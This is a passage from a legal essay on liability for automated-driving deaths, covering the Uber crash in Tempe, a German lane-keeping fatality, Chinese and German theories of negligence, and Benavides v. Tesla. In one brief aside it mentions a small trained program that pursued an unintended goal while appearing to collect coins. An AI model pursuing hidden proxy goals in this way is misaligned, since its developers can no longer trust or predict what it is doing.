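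The missing provision for pedestrians outside crosswalks is harder to classify. Uber trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that simulated jaywalkers. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met real jaywalkers, and Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. The company therefore knew of the hazard, even if the engineers who wrote the prediction software never thought of it. That gap between the company's knowledge and the engineers' would hardly matter in a negligence case, because the training course is strong evidence that a reasonable developer would have foreseen the hazard. Uber later added the missing provision and made the software keep the past positions of objects it tracked. In the company's own simulation, a version from September 2018, six months after the crash, recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact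 and braked in time.

All of the trade-offs depended on the operator noticing what the software missed. The delay gave her time to act, and she took the place of Volvo's braking. Uber's most serious design oversight was a false assumption about the human user, like that of the delivery company that expected one person to watch forty dots on a map.

### One operator, rarely checked

According to the NTSB, Vasquez spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She last looked down six seconds before the impact, for about five seconds. Records from the streaming service showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip. She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the tablet that operators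 use to report problems to Uber. The tablet's data showed no interaction at that point.

An attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The NTSB estimated that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond.

This kind of inattention was also predictable. The NTSB cites research going back to 1982 showing that people monitor automation poorly and are worse at noticing its failures when it rarely fails, which specialists call automation complacency. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) describes how Google let employees commute in self-driving test cars in 2013 and told them to watch the road. They typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and slept, and Google ended the experiment within weeks.

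Uber had similar evidence about its own staff. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, fired nine and retrained the rest. The true number was probably higher, because supervisors seldom reviewed footage from the cameras facing the operators, and usually only after someone reported a colleague. Wired reports that one of the nine had designed the office poster warning operators not to use their phones. Another reported himself for taking a photograph at a red light, and the video showed him still typing after the car moved off, which he did not remember doing. Both said they would not have taken out their phones with a second person in the car.

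Until autumn 2017, a second person in the car noted the software's mistakes on a laptop. Uber then had the driver do this on the tablet. The company told the NTSB that the change let it put more cars on the road. Former employees told Wired that managers were pressing operators to "crush miles", and some had heard that the change was meant to save on labour, which Uber denies. Cruise, a competitor owned by General Motors, used two people per car, according to Fortune (2019). Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers, urging them to restore the second operator and cut the number of cars.

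A simple calculation shows how much each safeguard could have helped. Assume that an operator misses a hazard whenever she is looking down, which exaggerates the danger of short glances. A lone operator who looked down for as much of the time as Vasquez did would miss 34% of hazards. Two such operators, looking away independently, would both miss 12%. If Volvo's braking system failed to prevent 3 in 20 crashes, as in its simulation, adding it would cut these figures to 5% with one operator and less than 2% with two. The failures would not be independent in practice, and a companion would probably make the driver look up more often. But Uber had removed both safeguards while its software still could not anticipate jaywalkers.

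Nobody at Uber had the sole job of weighing such decisions together. The self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also managed safety, despite having no experience in safety management.

The NTSB nevertheless named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to counter complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. Bruce Landsberg, the Board's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" in an added statement. He said Uber's managers had also shown automation complacency when they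 removed the second operator because everything was going well.

### A settlement, a letter and a plea

Uber reached a private settlement with Herzberg's family two weeks after the crash, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Operator of self-driving Uber that struck, killed Tempe woman pleads not guilty* (2020), so no court had to decide the family's claim, whether for a design defect or for negligence. Uber would probably have done badly at trial. Employers generally have to pay for harm that their employees carelessly cause at work, so blaming Vasquez would not have protected the company, and Volvo's braking system, already in the car, was a safer alternative. Uber could have argued for lower damages because Herzberg was careless too. The family would have had to prove the engineering facts without the NTSB's report, which federal law bars from evidence in suits for damages.

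The criminal case took more than five years. Tempe is in Maricopa County, whose prosecutors had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so they passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. On 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and returned the case to Maricopa County (Polk, 2019). Her office did not explain its reasons (Jones Day, 2019). The decision came eight months before the NTSB adopted its report on Uber's safety culture.

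Polk also recommended an expert analysis of the video to determine what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen". In August 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide, and she pleaded not guilty the following month. Maricopa County's chief prosecutor, Allister Adel, presented the case as distracted driving in a statement quoted in KTAR's *Woman indicted in Tempe self-driving Uber accident that killed pedestrian*.

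On 28 July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). The original charge carried at least a year in prison, according to Scripps News. The Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* explains that her endangerment offence was an "undesignated" felony, which a court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

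Negligent homicide in Arizona requires criminal negligence and a death. Endangerment requires recklessness, a more culpable state of mind, but only a substantial risk of death or injury. Her plea to endangerment therefore fits a driver who knew that looking away was dangerous and did it anyway. It also meant prosecutors did not have to prove that she, rather than the car's design, had caused the death. A trial on that question would have been a jury's best chance to hear about the disabled brakes and the missing second operator.

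### Whether the blame fell on the right person

The case for charging Vasquez is good. Watching the road was her main task, she had three weeks of training, and she knew that using a phone at the wheel could cost her the job. Complacency explains why an operator's attention drifts, but it does not excuse playing a television programme, and hers was already playing before the car reached a public road. An operator watching the road would have had at least two seconds to react. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly, but only an operator who waited for the car's alert, 0.2 seconds before impact, would have needed to.

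Critics object that the law punished the nearest human for faults in a system she had not designed and could not change. Some scholars call a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because she absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs an impact. *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024), a chapter in a book on robots and criminal law, treats the case as typical of a tendency to hold users responsible instead of developers. It questions whether someone who merely supervises a car is mentally ready to regain control of it. Whether the programmers could be criminally liable is a separate and harder question.

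Marc Green, a specialist in human perception and reaction, goes further in *Death By Uber 4*. He argues that the NTSB contradicted itself by calling the loss of vigilance inevitable after 72 routine trips and then naming Vasquez as the probable cause. He thinks the term "automation complacency" is part of the problem because it implies that the fault lies in the operator's mind. In an earlier instalment on his website, Visual Expert, he criticises the police for ignoring how much worse people perform when supervising a self-driving car than when driving an ordinary one.

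This last criticism matters legally because a jury would have had to compare Vasquez with a reasonable person supervising a car that had required her to take over only once that night, for a few seconds. If most people's attention would lapse in that situation, a lapse is hardly the gross deviation that criminal negligence requires. But this defence is much stronger for a driver whose mind wandered than for one who was watching a television programme. It also makes Uber's conduct look worse, because relying on a lone operator was more careless if a lapse was predictable.

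A death can have several legal causes, and this one would probably not have happened if either Vasquez had been watching the road or Volvo's automatic braking had been on. Prosecutors could therefore charge Vasquez without concluding that Uber had done nothing wrong. The criticism is much stronger against Polk's decision not to charge Uber. Polk may have had sound reasons, since proving a crime against a corporation is difficult, but she published none, so nobody outside her office can tell whether she considered the earlier phone violations or Miller's email.

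The evidence against Vasquez was also clearer than the evidence against Uber. A camera had recorded Vasquez looking down, and a jury could understand the video in seconds. Uber's part consisted of decisions about software, staffing and brakes that different people had made over many months, and most of those decisions were defensible on their own. A prosecutor who starts with the clearest evidence will tend to charge the operator, even without any wish to protect the company.

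Punishing operators is also a weak way to prevent crashes. Uber had already fired nine people for using their phones, and Vasquez still looked at hers. Its cars had cameras facing the operator before the crash, but the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed Vasquez's recordings. When testing resumed in December 2018, each car had two operators, and a new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor.

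## A lane-keeping car in Germany, and when an oversight is criminal negligence

In Tempe, prosecutors could charge a driver who should have been watching the road. In a 2012 crash near Aschaffenburg, Bavaria, the driver was unconscious, so suspicion could fall only on the people behind the car's lane-keeping assistance. This system steers a car back when it drifts out of its lane.

### The crash and the closed investigation

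Eric Hilgendorf, a criminal law professor at the University of Würzburg, has discussed the case repeatedly. Geisberger (2020), in *Offene Fragen im Kontext von automatisiertem Fahren und AI*, quotes the account from one of Hilgendorf's lectures. The driver had a stroke as he entered a small town, and his hands stayed on the wheel. The car moved to the right and would normally have stopped in some bushes, but the lane-keeping system steered it back onto the road. The car travelled another 1.5 kilometres, then killed a young mother and her child and injured the father.

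The public prosecutor closed the investigation. In the passage that Geisberger quotes, the prosecutor relied on the principle of social adequacy, under which conduct that society accepts as normal is not criminal merely because it occasionally causes harm. The prosecutor reasoned from this that a safety system need not exhaust every technical possibility. In *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that Hilgendorf supervised, Kızılırmak (2025) reports a second ground, the protective purpose of the norm, under which a careless person is liable only for the kinds of harm that the broken rule exists to prevent.

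Several facts are uncertain. Kızılırmak writes that the driver had a heart attack, not a stroke, and reports the prosecutor's reasoning second-hand. Both accounts rely on Hilgendorf, so they do not confirm each other, and neither gives the car's make or speed. The case against the system depends on whether the car would have stopped in the bushes, which no criminal court examined.

Compensation was simpler because, under Germany's *Road Traffic Act* (1952), the keeper of a vehicle must compensate anyone it injures, without proof of fault, unless force majeure caused the accident.

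Kızılırmak considers the driver blameless because he was unconscious, but unconsciousness does not always excuse a driver. Germany's highest criminal court, the BGH (1994), held that a driver with a seizure disorder can be responsible for driving at all, because the carelessness lies in the earlier decision to drive. Neither account of the Aschaffenburg crash mentions any earlier illness. But the same reasoning applies to a manufacturer, whose carelessness, if any, happened years before the crash.

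### Criminal negligence, element by element

In Germany, a person who causes a death through carelessness commits negligent homicide, and can be guilty even if they never thought of the danger. Unlike the American Model Penal Code, German law does not require the carelessness to be gross. As written, the law therefore makes it easier to treat a design oversight as a crime in Germany than in Arizona. However, a German company cannot commit a crime and can receive only an administrative fine, as Kızılırmak explains, so a prosecutor has to find a person inside the company to charge.

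Suppose the lane-keeping system's designers had never considered an unconscious driver. Causation would be the easiest element to prove. If Hilgendorf's account is right, the mother and child would have lived without the system. Causation would be harder to prove if the prosecutor blamed the designers for leaving something out, such as a way to detect that the driver had collapsed. The court would then have to decide what would have happened if the system had included it.

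Foreseeability would also be hard to dispute. The BGH's judgment on drivers with seizures was 18 years old, so nobody in the industry could claim that an unconscious driver was unimaginable. It was less obvious that lane-keeping could make such an emergency worse, because keeping a car on the road seems helpful. But an engineer who had considered the situation would soon have noticed that nobody would be braking. The designers needed to foresee only that drivers sometimes stop responding, not whether the cause would be a stroke or a heart attack.

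The standard of care is much the same as in American negligence law, although some German scholars prefer to judge defendants by their own knowledge and abilities. *Fahrlässigkeitsdelikte*, a set of teaching slides from the Institut für Kriminologie und Wirtschaftsstrafrecht, objects that only an objective standard can determine how hard people must try to acquire knowledge they lack. This matters for oversights because they consist of missing knowledge. A conscientious engineer would have asked what the system does when the driver does nothing.

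The designers could reply that the whole profession assumed an attentive driver, but the definitions they could cite set out what drivers must do. *Rechtsfolgen zunehmender Fahrzeugautomatisierung*, published in January 2012 by a project group at Germany's federal road research institute (BASt), used the driver's attention to traffic and constant ability to steer as essential criteria for distinguishing levels of automation. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Autonomous vehicles* lists lane-keeping under "assisted driving", which requires the driver to monitor the system constantly. A designer who reads these requirements as a prediction of what drivers will do has made a false assumption about the user.

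The prosecutor's main difficulty is proving that the harm was avoidable. At 50 km/h, the usual limit in German towns, a car takes 108 seconds to travel 1.5 kilometres. A system that sounded an alarm after 15 seconds without steering from the driver, and switched itself off 30 seconds later, would have stopped steering with 875 metres still to go. At 100 km/h, it would have had 250 metres left. But the car would then have left the road elsewhere, perhaps where other people were walking, and the system might have mistaken the weight of the driver's hands for steering and stayed on. Braking would have been safer, but Kızılırmak notes that in 2012 cars with such simple lane-keeping could not take over in a medical emergency.

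Geisberger asks whether the system should have switched itself off in built-up areas. This is the prosecutor's best alternative, because it would not have required the car to detect illness, and the car would have run into the bushes if the stroke happened inside the town's limits. But on the prevailing German view, a court must acquit if the victims might well have died even with proper care. The uncertainty about whether the car would have run into the bushes therefore favours the defendant.

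### How much danger the law permits

Even a foreseeable and avoidable death is not a crime if it results from a permitted risk. Under this doctrine, a useful activity may create some danger as long as those responsible take the required care. Without it, anyone who sold cars could be guilty of negligence, because every carmaker knows that some of its cars will kill people. In *Autos verklagen* (2018), a trade magazine article, Hilgendorf calls accidents unavoidable. In *Automatisiertes Fahren als Herausforderung für Ethik und Rechtswissenschaft* (2020), he writes that automated driving could make roads considerably safer, and asks how much risk society is prepared to accept in traffic.

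Suppose a lane-keeping system prevents 40 deaths a year among drivers who drift off the road, and causes one by keeping an unconscious driver's car on the road. The net saving of 39 lives justifies selling the system, but not yet selling it without a way to detect unconscious drivers. If a detector would prevent the one death and preserve the other benefits, leaving it out exposes people to unnecessary danger. Leaving it out is defensible if it would switch the system off by mistake so often that two of the 40 people saved would die. The permitted risk is therefore the risk that remains after reasonable precautions, and the maker must look for those precautions even when the system saves more lives than it takes.

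In Germany, the doctrine of permitted risk keeps ordinary mistakes out of the criminal courts, much as the requirement of a gross deviation does in the United States. But the German doctrine depends on a judgement about the activity as well as the person.

The Aschaffenburg prosecutor's reasoning, that a safety system need not exhaust every technical possibility, does not quite fit the facts as Hilgendorf tells them. It works well when a system fails to rescue someone. An airbag maker, for example, is not criminally liable merely because a better airbag was conceivable. But this system reportedly steered the car away from the bushes and towards the family, so it created a danger that an ordinary car would not have posed. According to Kızılırmak, Hilgendorf's article on the case treats social adequacy as a helpful but vague criterion. The prosecutor may still have reached the right result,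 because it was so doubtful that the deaths were avoidable.

### After the first accident

Once the designers know about the crash, they no longer have to imagine that lane-keeping could carry an unconscious driver into a town, and other manufacturers can read about it too. An engineer who then released the same design without reconsidering it could not claim to have overlooked the problem. If the engineer recognised the danger and accepted that people might die, a prosecutor could even consider an intentional offence.

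Kızılırmak writes that cars can now take control when a driver has a medical emergency, and that the duty of care has risen as a result. A design that was defensible in 2012 could therefore be negligent today.

German law also expects manufacturers to monitor cars already on the road and to respond to dangers they discover, by warning owners or, if necessary, recalling the cars. A warning would achieve little here, because a driver who has an unexpected stroke cannot act on it. Disabling lane-keeping in every car would remove the danger, but in the example above it would save one life and lead to 40 deaths. The sensible response would be to reprogram the system if possible, for instance to switch off in towns, and to build detection into new models.

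These decisions belong to managers more than to programmers, and managers have been prosecuted for them. In its leather spray judgment of 1990, the BGH largely upheld the convictions of company managers who had kept a shoe-care spray on the market after customers reported serious breathing problems. Nobody had identified the harmful ingredient, but the court accepted that the spray had caused the illnesses because the evidence excluded other explanations. A manufacturer that receives repeated reports of the same failure therefore cannot safely wait to act until its engineers have explained how the software caused it.

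Most failures to respond have milder consequences. In *Fahrzeugrückrufe im Jahr 2015*, the German government reported, in answer to a parliamentary question about fines under product safety law, that two vehicle manufacturers had broken their duty to notify the authorities.

### Which programmer had control

Marta Bo's *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* examines when a programmer has enough control over a car's later behaviour to be criminally responsible for it. Bo argues that programmers' control can extend to what the car does on the road, because they decide in advance how it recognises objects, predicts movements and applies traffic rules. Proving that an accident would not have happened without the programmer's work is not enough, since that is also true of many blameless people. Bo also requires that the programmer was able to understand and foresee the risk, and that preventing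 it was part of their "functional obligations" (roughly, their job).

| Source of the accident | Whether the programmer had control, on Bo's analysis |
|---|---|
| A badly designed algorithm for recognising or predicting objects | In principle, yes |
| Training data that somebody else labelled wrongly | Arguably not, because the programmer could not foresee the error |
| Behaviour the car learned from live data | Only if the programmer could foresee the risk |
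| A dashboard or alert that leaves the driver passive | Arguably not, because designing it is somebody else's job |
| Hacking | Only if the attack was foreseeable and the programmer should have guarded against it |
| Failed communication between cars | No |
| A pedestrian who unforeseeably slips and falls into the road | No |

Bo's test would protect most programmers from blame for other people's mistakes, but it also makes guilt depend partly on how a company divides its work. The programmer who wrote the lane-keeping software had to keep the car in its lane, and it stayed there. Checking whether the driver was conscious is closer to interface design, which Bo places outside the programmer's job. If an analyst had to list everything that drivers might do, the analyst is a better candidate for prosecution. If nobody had that task, the fault lies with whoever organised the project, and a test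 designed for programmers would not identify that person. Uber's engineers in Tempe would have been more exposed to prosecution, because predicting where pedestrians would go was plainly somebody's job.

The answer about wrongly labelled data may change. Bo expects that programmers may eventually know enough about the reliability of data and machine learning to have a duty to check, but assumes they don't yet. The later experiments on flawed training make that assumption harder to defend, at least for large developers.

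### Two Chinese accounts of foresight

Chinese scholars have debated how specifically a designer must foresee an accident. Wei Chao, a law lecturer at Soochow University, considers fully automated cars that work as programmed and whose passengers use them properly in *自动驾驶汽车交通肇事的刑法归责* (2024; roughly, "Criminal responsibility for traffic accidents caused by self-driving cars"). Wei thinks such passengers are generally not guilty because, although starting the car contributes to the accident, they may rely on the manufacturer's promise that the car will obey traffic law.

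For manufacturers, Wei borrows the American Restatement's distinction between manufacturing and design defects. He treats the danger from a manufacturing defect, such as a weak material or a failed sensor, as a permitted risk if the manufacturer met the applicable standards. Carelessly failing to adopt a reasonable alternative design creates a risk the law does not permit, so a resulting death can be a crime.

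Wei also classifies a danger as a manufacturing defect if no current technology could remove it, whereas American law would treat a limitation that every car shares as part of the design. The difference could matter to a defendant, because Wei's classification links the defence that a danger was technically impossible to remove with the defence that the car complied with standards. These defences are separate, since an engineer may meet every standard and still miss an easy improvement.

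Wei rejects the possible defence that nobody can be careless about a decision that nobody can explain. His first reply is that the car is a black box to its users but not to its manufacturer, and that experts can analyse the code to find out why the car acted as it did. This is too optimistic about systems that learn. The researchers who trained a far smaller program to collect coins had to rebuild part of the game to discover what it was pursuing.

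Wei's other reply is that a manufacturer has to foresee that its car may hit somebody, but not the exact sequence of events, so the software doesn't have to be explained. He takes an example from a Japanese textbook in which a hotel guest smoked in bed and started a fire. It killed 32 people because the hotel lacked sprinklers and fire barriers. The head of the hotel needed to foresee what a fire would do to the guests, but not how it would start. A carmaker that does not understand its own system has all the more reason to expect accidents. If opacity were an excuse, manufacturers could escape punishment by making their software more complicated.

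This argument establishes foresight but not carelessness, and Wei accepts that some opacity will always remain. He would acquit a manufacturer that can prove it met all the relevant production standards, even if an inexplicable decision by the system caused the death. This limit on liability is sensible, but it seems to shift the burden of proof from the prosecutor to the defendant.

Wei tests his theory on an example in which a car fails to recognise a pedestrian whose white clothes match a bright sky. He bases it on a 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white lorry trailer. To judge whether the danger was foreseeable, he describes it in general terms, as a system that cannot distinguish a person from the background, which any carmaker should anticipate. He infers that the danger was avoidable because Tesla improved its software soon after the real crash. But a quick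 repair shows only that engineers could fix the problem once they knew about it, and a court also has to decide whether they should have found it earlier. Kızılırmak reports that American safety regulators investigated the real crash and found no defect in the system's design or performance.

In Wei's second example, a car mistakes a dark-skinned pedestrian for the road surface. He cites research in which detection rates were 5% lower for people with darker skin. He argues that even a manufacturer that has tried hard to reduce this difference cannot call what remains a permitted risk, because the state would then be giving some people less protection than others. His argument would keep such a car off the road even if it was safer for everybody than a human driver. Wei puts equal treatment above the total number of lives saved, and a reader who cares more about the total will reject his conclusion.

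Zhou Guangquan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, takes a more moderate position on foresight in *Theory of Negligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He requires more than a vague unease about the technology, but less than foresight of a fairly specific accident. He considers control of risk central to negligence. In his view, designers and manufacturers must gather information about what could go wrong and prepare systematic measures against it, as far as the technology of the time reasonably allows.

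The duty to gather information covers oversights because designers who never looked for a danger cannot use their ignorance of it as a defense. For the lane-keeping system, Zhou would presumably ask whether the designers had studied what happens when drivers stop responding, and what they could have done about it in 2012. They would not need to have foreseen a stroke in that particular town. But they might not be convicted under his standard, because they may have had no effective way to stop the car.

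### Whether these standards would criminalise innovation

Critics object that if general foresight were enough for negligence, every developer of self-driving cars would be a potential criminal. Scholars whom Wei cites argue that duties of care concern specific results of specific actions, and that requiring only abstract foresight would turn any act that could cause harm into negligence. Others, who fear that engineers would leave the field, prefer to rely on compensation and compulsory insurance. Bergmann (2026), in lecture slides on liability generally, notes that liability is meant to improve safety but can hold back safety innovations, especially when the rules are unclear.

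Wei answers that foresight alone does not make a manufacturer guilty. It must also have failed to take a precaution that the law required. He adds that every industry could argue that punishment discourages progress, and that a court cannot ignore a completed offence for the sake of economic policy. Zhou likewise limits punishment through permitted risk and the principle that people may generally rely on others to do their part.

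These replies answer the objection only if developers can find out beforehand which precautions the law requires. They usually can for well-understood dangers, and Wei points to a Chinese plan for 72 national and industry standards for connected vehicles. A danger that nobody has considered is unlikely to be covered by a standard, and an engineer learns what the law required only after somebody has died. *Automatisierte Fahrzeuge und strafrechtliche Produkthaftung* (2025) examines this "unregulated" permitted risk, where a court has no written rule for identifying a defect. Zhou's duty to investigate is more useful to an engineer here than Wei's general foresight, because an engineer can carry out and record an investigation before anything goes wrong.

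If meeting a standard protects engineers from prosecution, the carmakers who help to write it partly set the limits of their own criminal liability. Geisberger quotes a 2019 document by eleven companies, including BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen, that aimed at industry-wide standards for automated driving. The document calls it impossible to foresee every combination of sun angle and pedestrians' clothing, and compares the remaining risk with the risks society accepted from airbags and new medicines. Wei would convict a manufacturer over a death involving almost exactly that combination if a reasonable design could have prevented it. Geisberger rejects the comparison with airbags, because nobody can estimate the risk of unknown situations by extrapolating from known ones, and asks who is entitled to decide what risk is permitted.

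## A Tesla on Autopilot and the jury's finding of a defective product

In American product liability cases, jurors often decide how much risk a carmaker may leave in its design. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held Tesla liable for a defective product in *Benavides v. Tesla*, which concerned a fatal crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. The jurors still put most of the blame on the driver. According to WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, a commentary by defence lawyers, the verdict was the first in the US to hold Tesla liable for a wrongful death tied directly to its Autopilot system.

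### The last minute

Autopilot combined cruise control, which managed the car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. Autopilot did not stop for stop signs or traffic lights. The car also had collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, though the parties disagreed about whether these were part of Autopilot. Engineers classify such a system as Level 2, which means the driver must watch the road throughout and be ready to act.

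Most of the undisputed facts appear in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), in which Judge Beth Bloom decided which claims the jury would hear. George McGee was driving his Model S at night on Card Sound Road, a two-lane road with almost no lighting. The cruise control kept to 45 mph on such roads, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph while Autosteer kept steering. About a minute before the crash, the display showed a message that the cruise control would not brake. McGee then dropped his phone and reached down for it.

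The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were near a Chevrolet Tahoe parked beyond the junction. The car's software detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but the car sounded no alarm and did not brake. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before impact, with only a visual alert. The car hit the Tahoe and pushed it into the couple, killing Benavides and seriously injuring Angulo.

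McGee admitted that a driver watching the road could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which is 11 seconds at his speed. With 1.5 seconds to react and fairly hard braking, at 0.7 g, he would have needed about 320 feet to stop. Autopilot shut off when he had 150 feet left, so the alert came too late to help him, but a driver watching the road could have stopped in time without it.

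### Three design decisions

Angulo and the estate of Benavides sued Tesla. They argued first that Autopilot worked outside its operating domain. In the owner's manual, Tesla restricted Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads and told drivers not to use it where there might be pedestrians or cyclists. Card Sound Road had sharp curves, cross traffic and pedestrians, yet McGee could switch Autopilot on there. Tesla could have prevented this, because the car's navigation system could identify the type of road and the software already used that information to limit speed.

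The plaintiffs also criticised how the car checked the driver's attention. It sensed only whether the driver was applying force to the steering wheel. After three warnings it disabled Autopilot for the rest of the drive, which Tesla called a "strikeout". But a driver could pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and turn Autopilot on again. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, and he turned Autopilot back on after an average of two and a half minutes. He had one strikeout earlier on the day of the crash.

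Hands on the wheel are an imperfect proxy for attention, like the proxies in the laboratory experiments, because a driver can hold the wheel without paying attention. To show that McGee was in control, Tesla (2025) stressed in its post-trial motion that the car had detected his hands continuously for the last 20 seconds, but he spent part of that time looking for his phone on the floor.

The last complaint was that Tesla's marketing invited drivers to rely on the system. In a 2016 video, Tesla said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". That year Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the car's radar would detect anything dense in its path, even an alien spaceship, and that automatic braking probably worked better with Autopilot on. When Tesla surveyed 675 drivers in Germany, 47 (7%) thought the car could drive itself. There was little evidence that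 the marketing influenced McGee. Nobody showed that he had seen the 2016 video, and he did not think Musk's statements had affected his decision to buy the car. But he had probably watched online videos about the car's features, including one of people driving with their hands off the wheel.

All three decisions depended on the driver supervising the system, much as Uber had relied on a lone operator in Tempe. Tesla could not plausibly say that it had never thought of the danger, because the NTSB had written to it in 2017, after the crash in which a Tesla failed to detect a white lorry trailer. The NTSB urged Tesla and five other carmakers to limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and to monitor drivers' attention better. Tesla did not reply. It maintained that the car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had later rejected the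 recommendations. By 2019, the question was whether Tesla had misjudged a known risk.

### What an ordinary driver would expect

Florida courts use two tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it as intended or in another reasonably foreseeable way. Florida's Supreme Court held in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) that the claimant does not have to propose a safer design, declining to follow the Restatement on this point.

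McGee testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes and stop for a parked car. The product's name and Musk's remarks about braking made this belief look less unusual, though one driver's belief does not establish what ordinary consumers expect. The German survey is weaker evidence for either side. Most of the drivers surveyed knew that the car could not drive itself, but a driver can know that and still expect it to brake for a parked car.

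Tesla replied that nobody expects a car to stop while the driver is pressing the accelerator, and that no car sold in 2019 would have avoided this crash. Its expert had driven a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo from that year towards the side of a parked Tahoe at night. Bloom allowed the jury to hear about those tests but excluded daytime tests at 25 mph because they were too unlike the crash. Tesla's point about the accelerator is persuasive on braking, but it does not explain the missing alarm, because a car can sound an alarm without overriding its driver. To justify the lack of a warning, Tesla relied on industry practice, under which collision warnings reacted only to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane.

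Under this test, a company's claims about a product can make it defective. Two carmakers could sell identical software, and only the one that promised more would fall short of its customers' expectations. This distinction has some basis, because a driver who trusts the software more will probably watch the road less. But the test gives engineers little guidance, because they can't easily find out what ordinary people expect of a technology that most people have never used.

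### Whether a safer design would have prevented the crash

Under the Restatement's risk-utility test, the claimant must show a reasonable alternative design. Florida law requires jurors to consider the state of the art when the product was made, so a safeguard that became possible only later does not count. The parties argued over four alternative designs.

| Alternative design | Evidence that it was feasible in 2019 | Main objection |
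|---|---|---|
| Block Autopilot on unsuitable roads | Cadillac's system did this, and Tesla's cars could identify the type of road | McGee could still have sped and dropped his phone |
| Suspend inattentive drivers for a week | Tesla later adopted such a policy | Nobody could be sure how McGee would have responded |
| Watch the driver with a camera | Four cars on sale had one | McGee might have ignored its alerts too |
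| Brake for objects outside the lane | None: no car did this, according to Tesla | False alarms could cause other crashes |

Automatic braking would have been the most direct way to prevent the crash, but it had the weakest evidence of feasibility. Tesla explained that the software had detected the Tahoe in "shadow mode", which collected data for future features and could not operate the brakes. The other alternatives were plainly possible, but they would have prevented the crash only by changing McGee's behavior.

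Tesla defended allowing Autopilot on unsuitable roads by arguing that more than 70 models had driver assistance in 2019 and only one, a Cadillac, restricted it by location. The comparison was imperfect because the Cadillac let drivers take their hands off the wheel and Tesla's system did not. Tesla also argued that a restriction would take a safety feature away from drivers on other roads, and that drivers should decide when to use it. The argument about drivers' choice is hard to accept because Tesla already prevented them from using Autopilot with a door open, a seatbelt unfastened or the headlights off.

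The argument over the one-week suspension was closer. Tesla objected that earlier suspensions would have changed the timing of McGee's later strikeouts, so nobody could know whether Autopilot would have been off that night. McGee's strikeout on his final drive largely answers this, because it would have turned Autopilot off if an earlier suspension hadn't already done so. Autopilot could have been on at the junction only if the threat of suspension had made McGee more careful, which was the purpose of the policy. Bloom rejected Tesla's objection for similar reasons.

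It is still unclear whether McGee would have stopped if he had been driving an ordinary car. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have dropped his phone anyway, and that other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot. But a driver who has to steer cannot search the floor for long before the car drifts. McGee also used Autopilot for at least 84% of his driving time, so his behaviour with it is weak evidence of how he would have driven without it. The plaintiffs did not have to prove with certainty that he would have stopped, and Bloom left the question to the jury.

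### Why misuse can count against the design

Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. He was speeding, he knew the road and its stop sign, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. Nothing in the car prevented him from braking. Tesla added that any safety feature, even a seatbelt, may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting everybody else, and that making carmakers pay for those few would discourage them from introducing new features.

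Both of Florida's tests nevertheless cover reasonably foreseeable uses as well as intended ones. A maker can often remove a predictable danger with one design change, whereas relying on users requires all of them to be careful every time. The injured person may also be a bystander who never chose the product or read its manual. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton report in *USA Trends and Developments* (2026) that judges in software cases now ask whether design choices predictably shape what users do.

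Florida law does not require a foolproof product or make the manufacturer liable for every accident. A sufficiently bizarre misuse can relieve the manufacturer of liability, but dropping a phone is not bizarre. Tesla pointed out that drivers were distracted by phones long before Autopilot existed. This helps Tesla on causation, because McGee might have done the same in another car, but hurts it on foreseeability, because designers should expect a common lapse.

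Tesla also described McGee as an extreme outlier, and his 23 strikeouts suggest that he was. A manufacturer cannot anticipate every reckless customer, but Tesla's software had already identified this one. It recorded every strikeout and still let him continue using Autopilot after a stop of a few minutes.

As with lane-keeping in Germany, a net saving of lives would not by itself excuse leaving out a worthwhile safeguard. Tesla argued more persuasively that the plaintiffs had not shown that restricting Autopilot to certain roads would make driving safer overall.

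### How the warning claim differed

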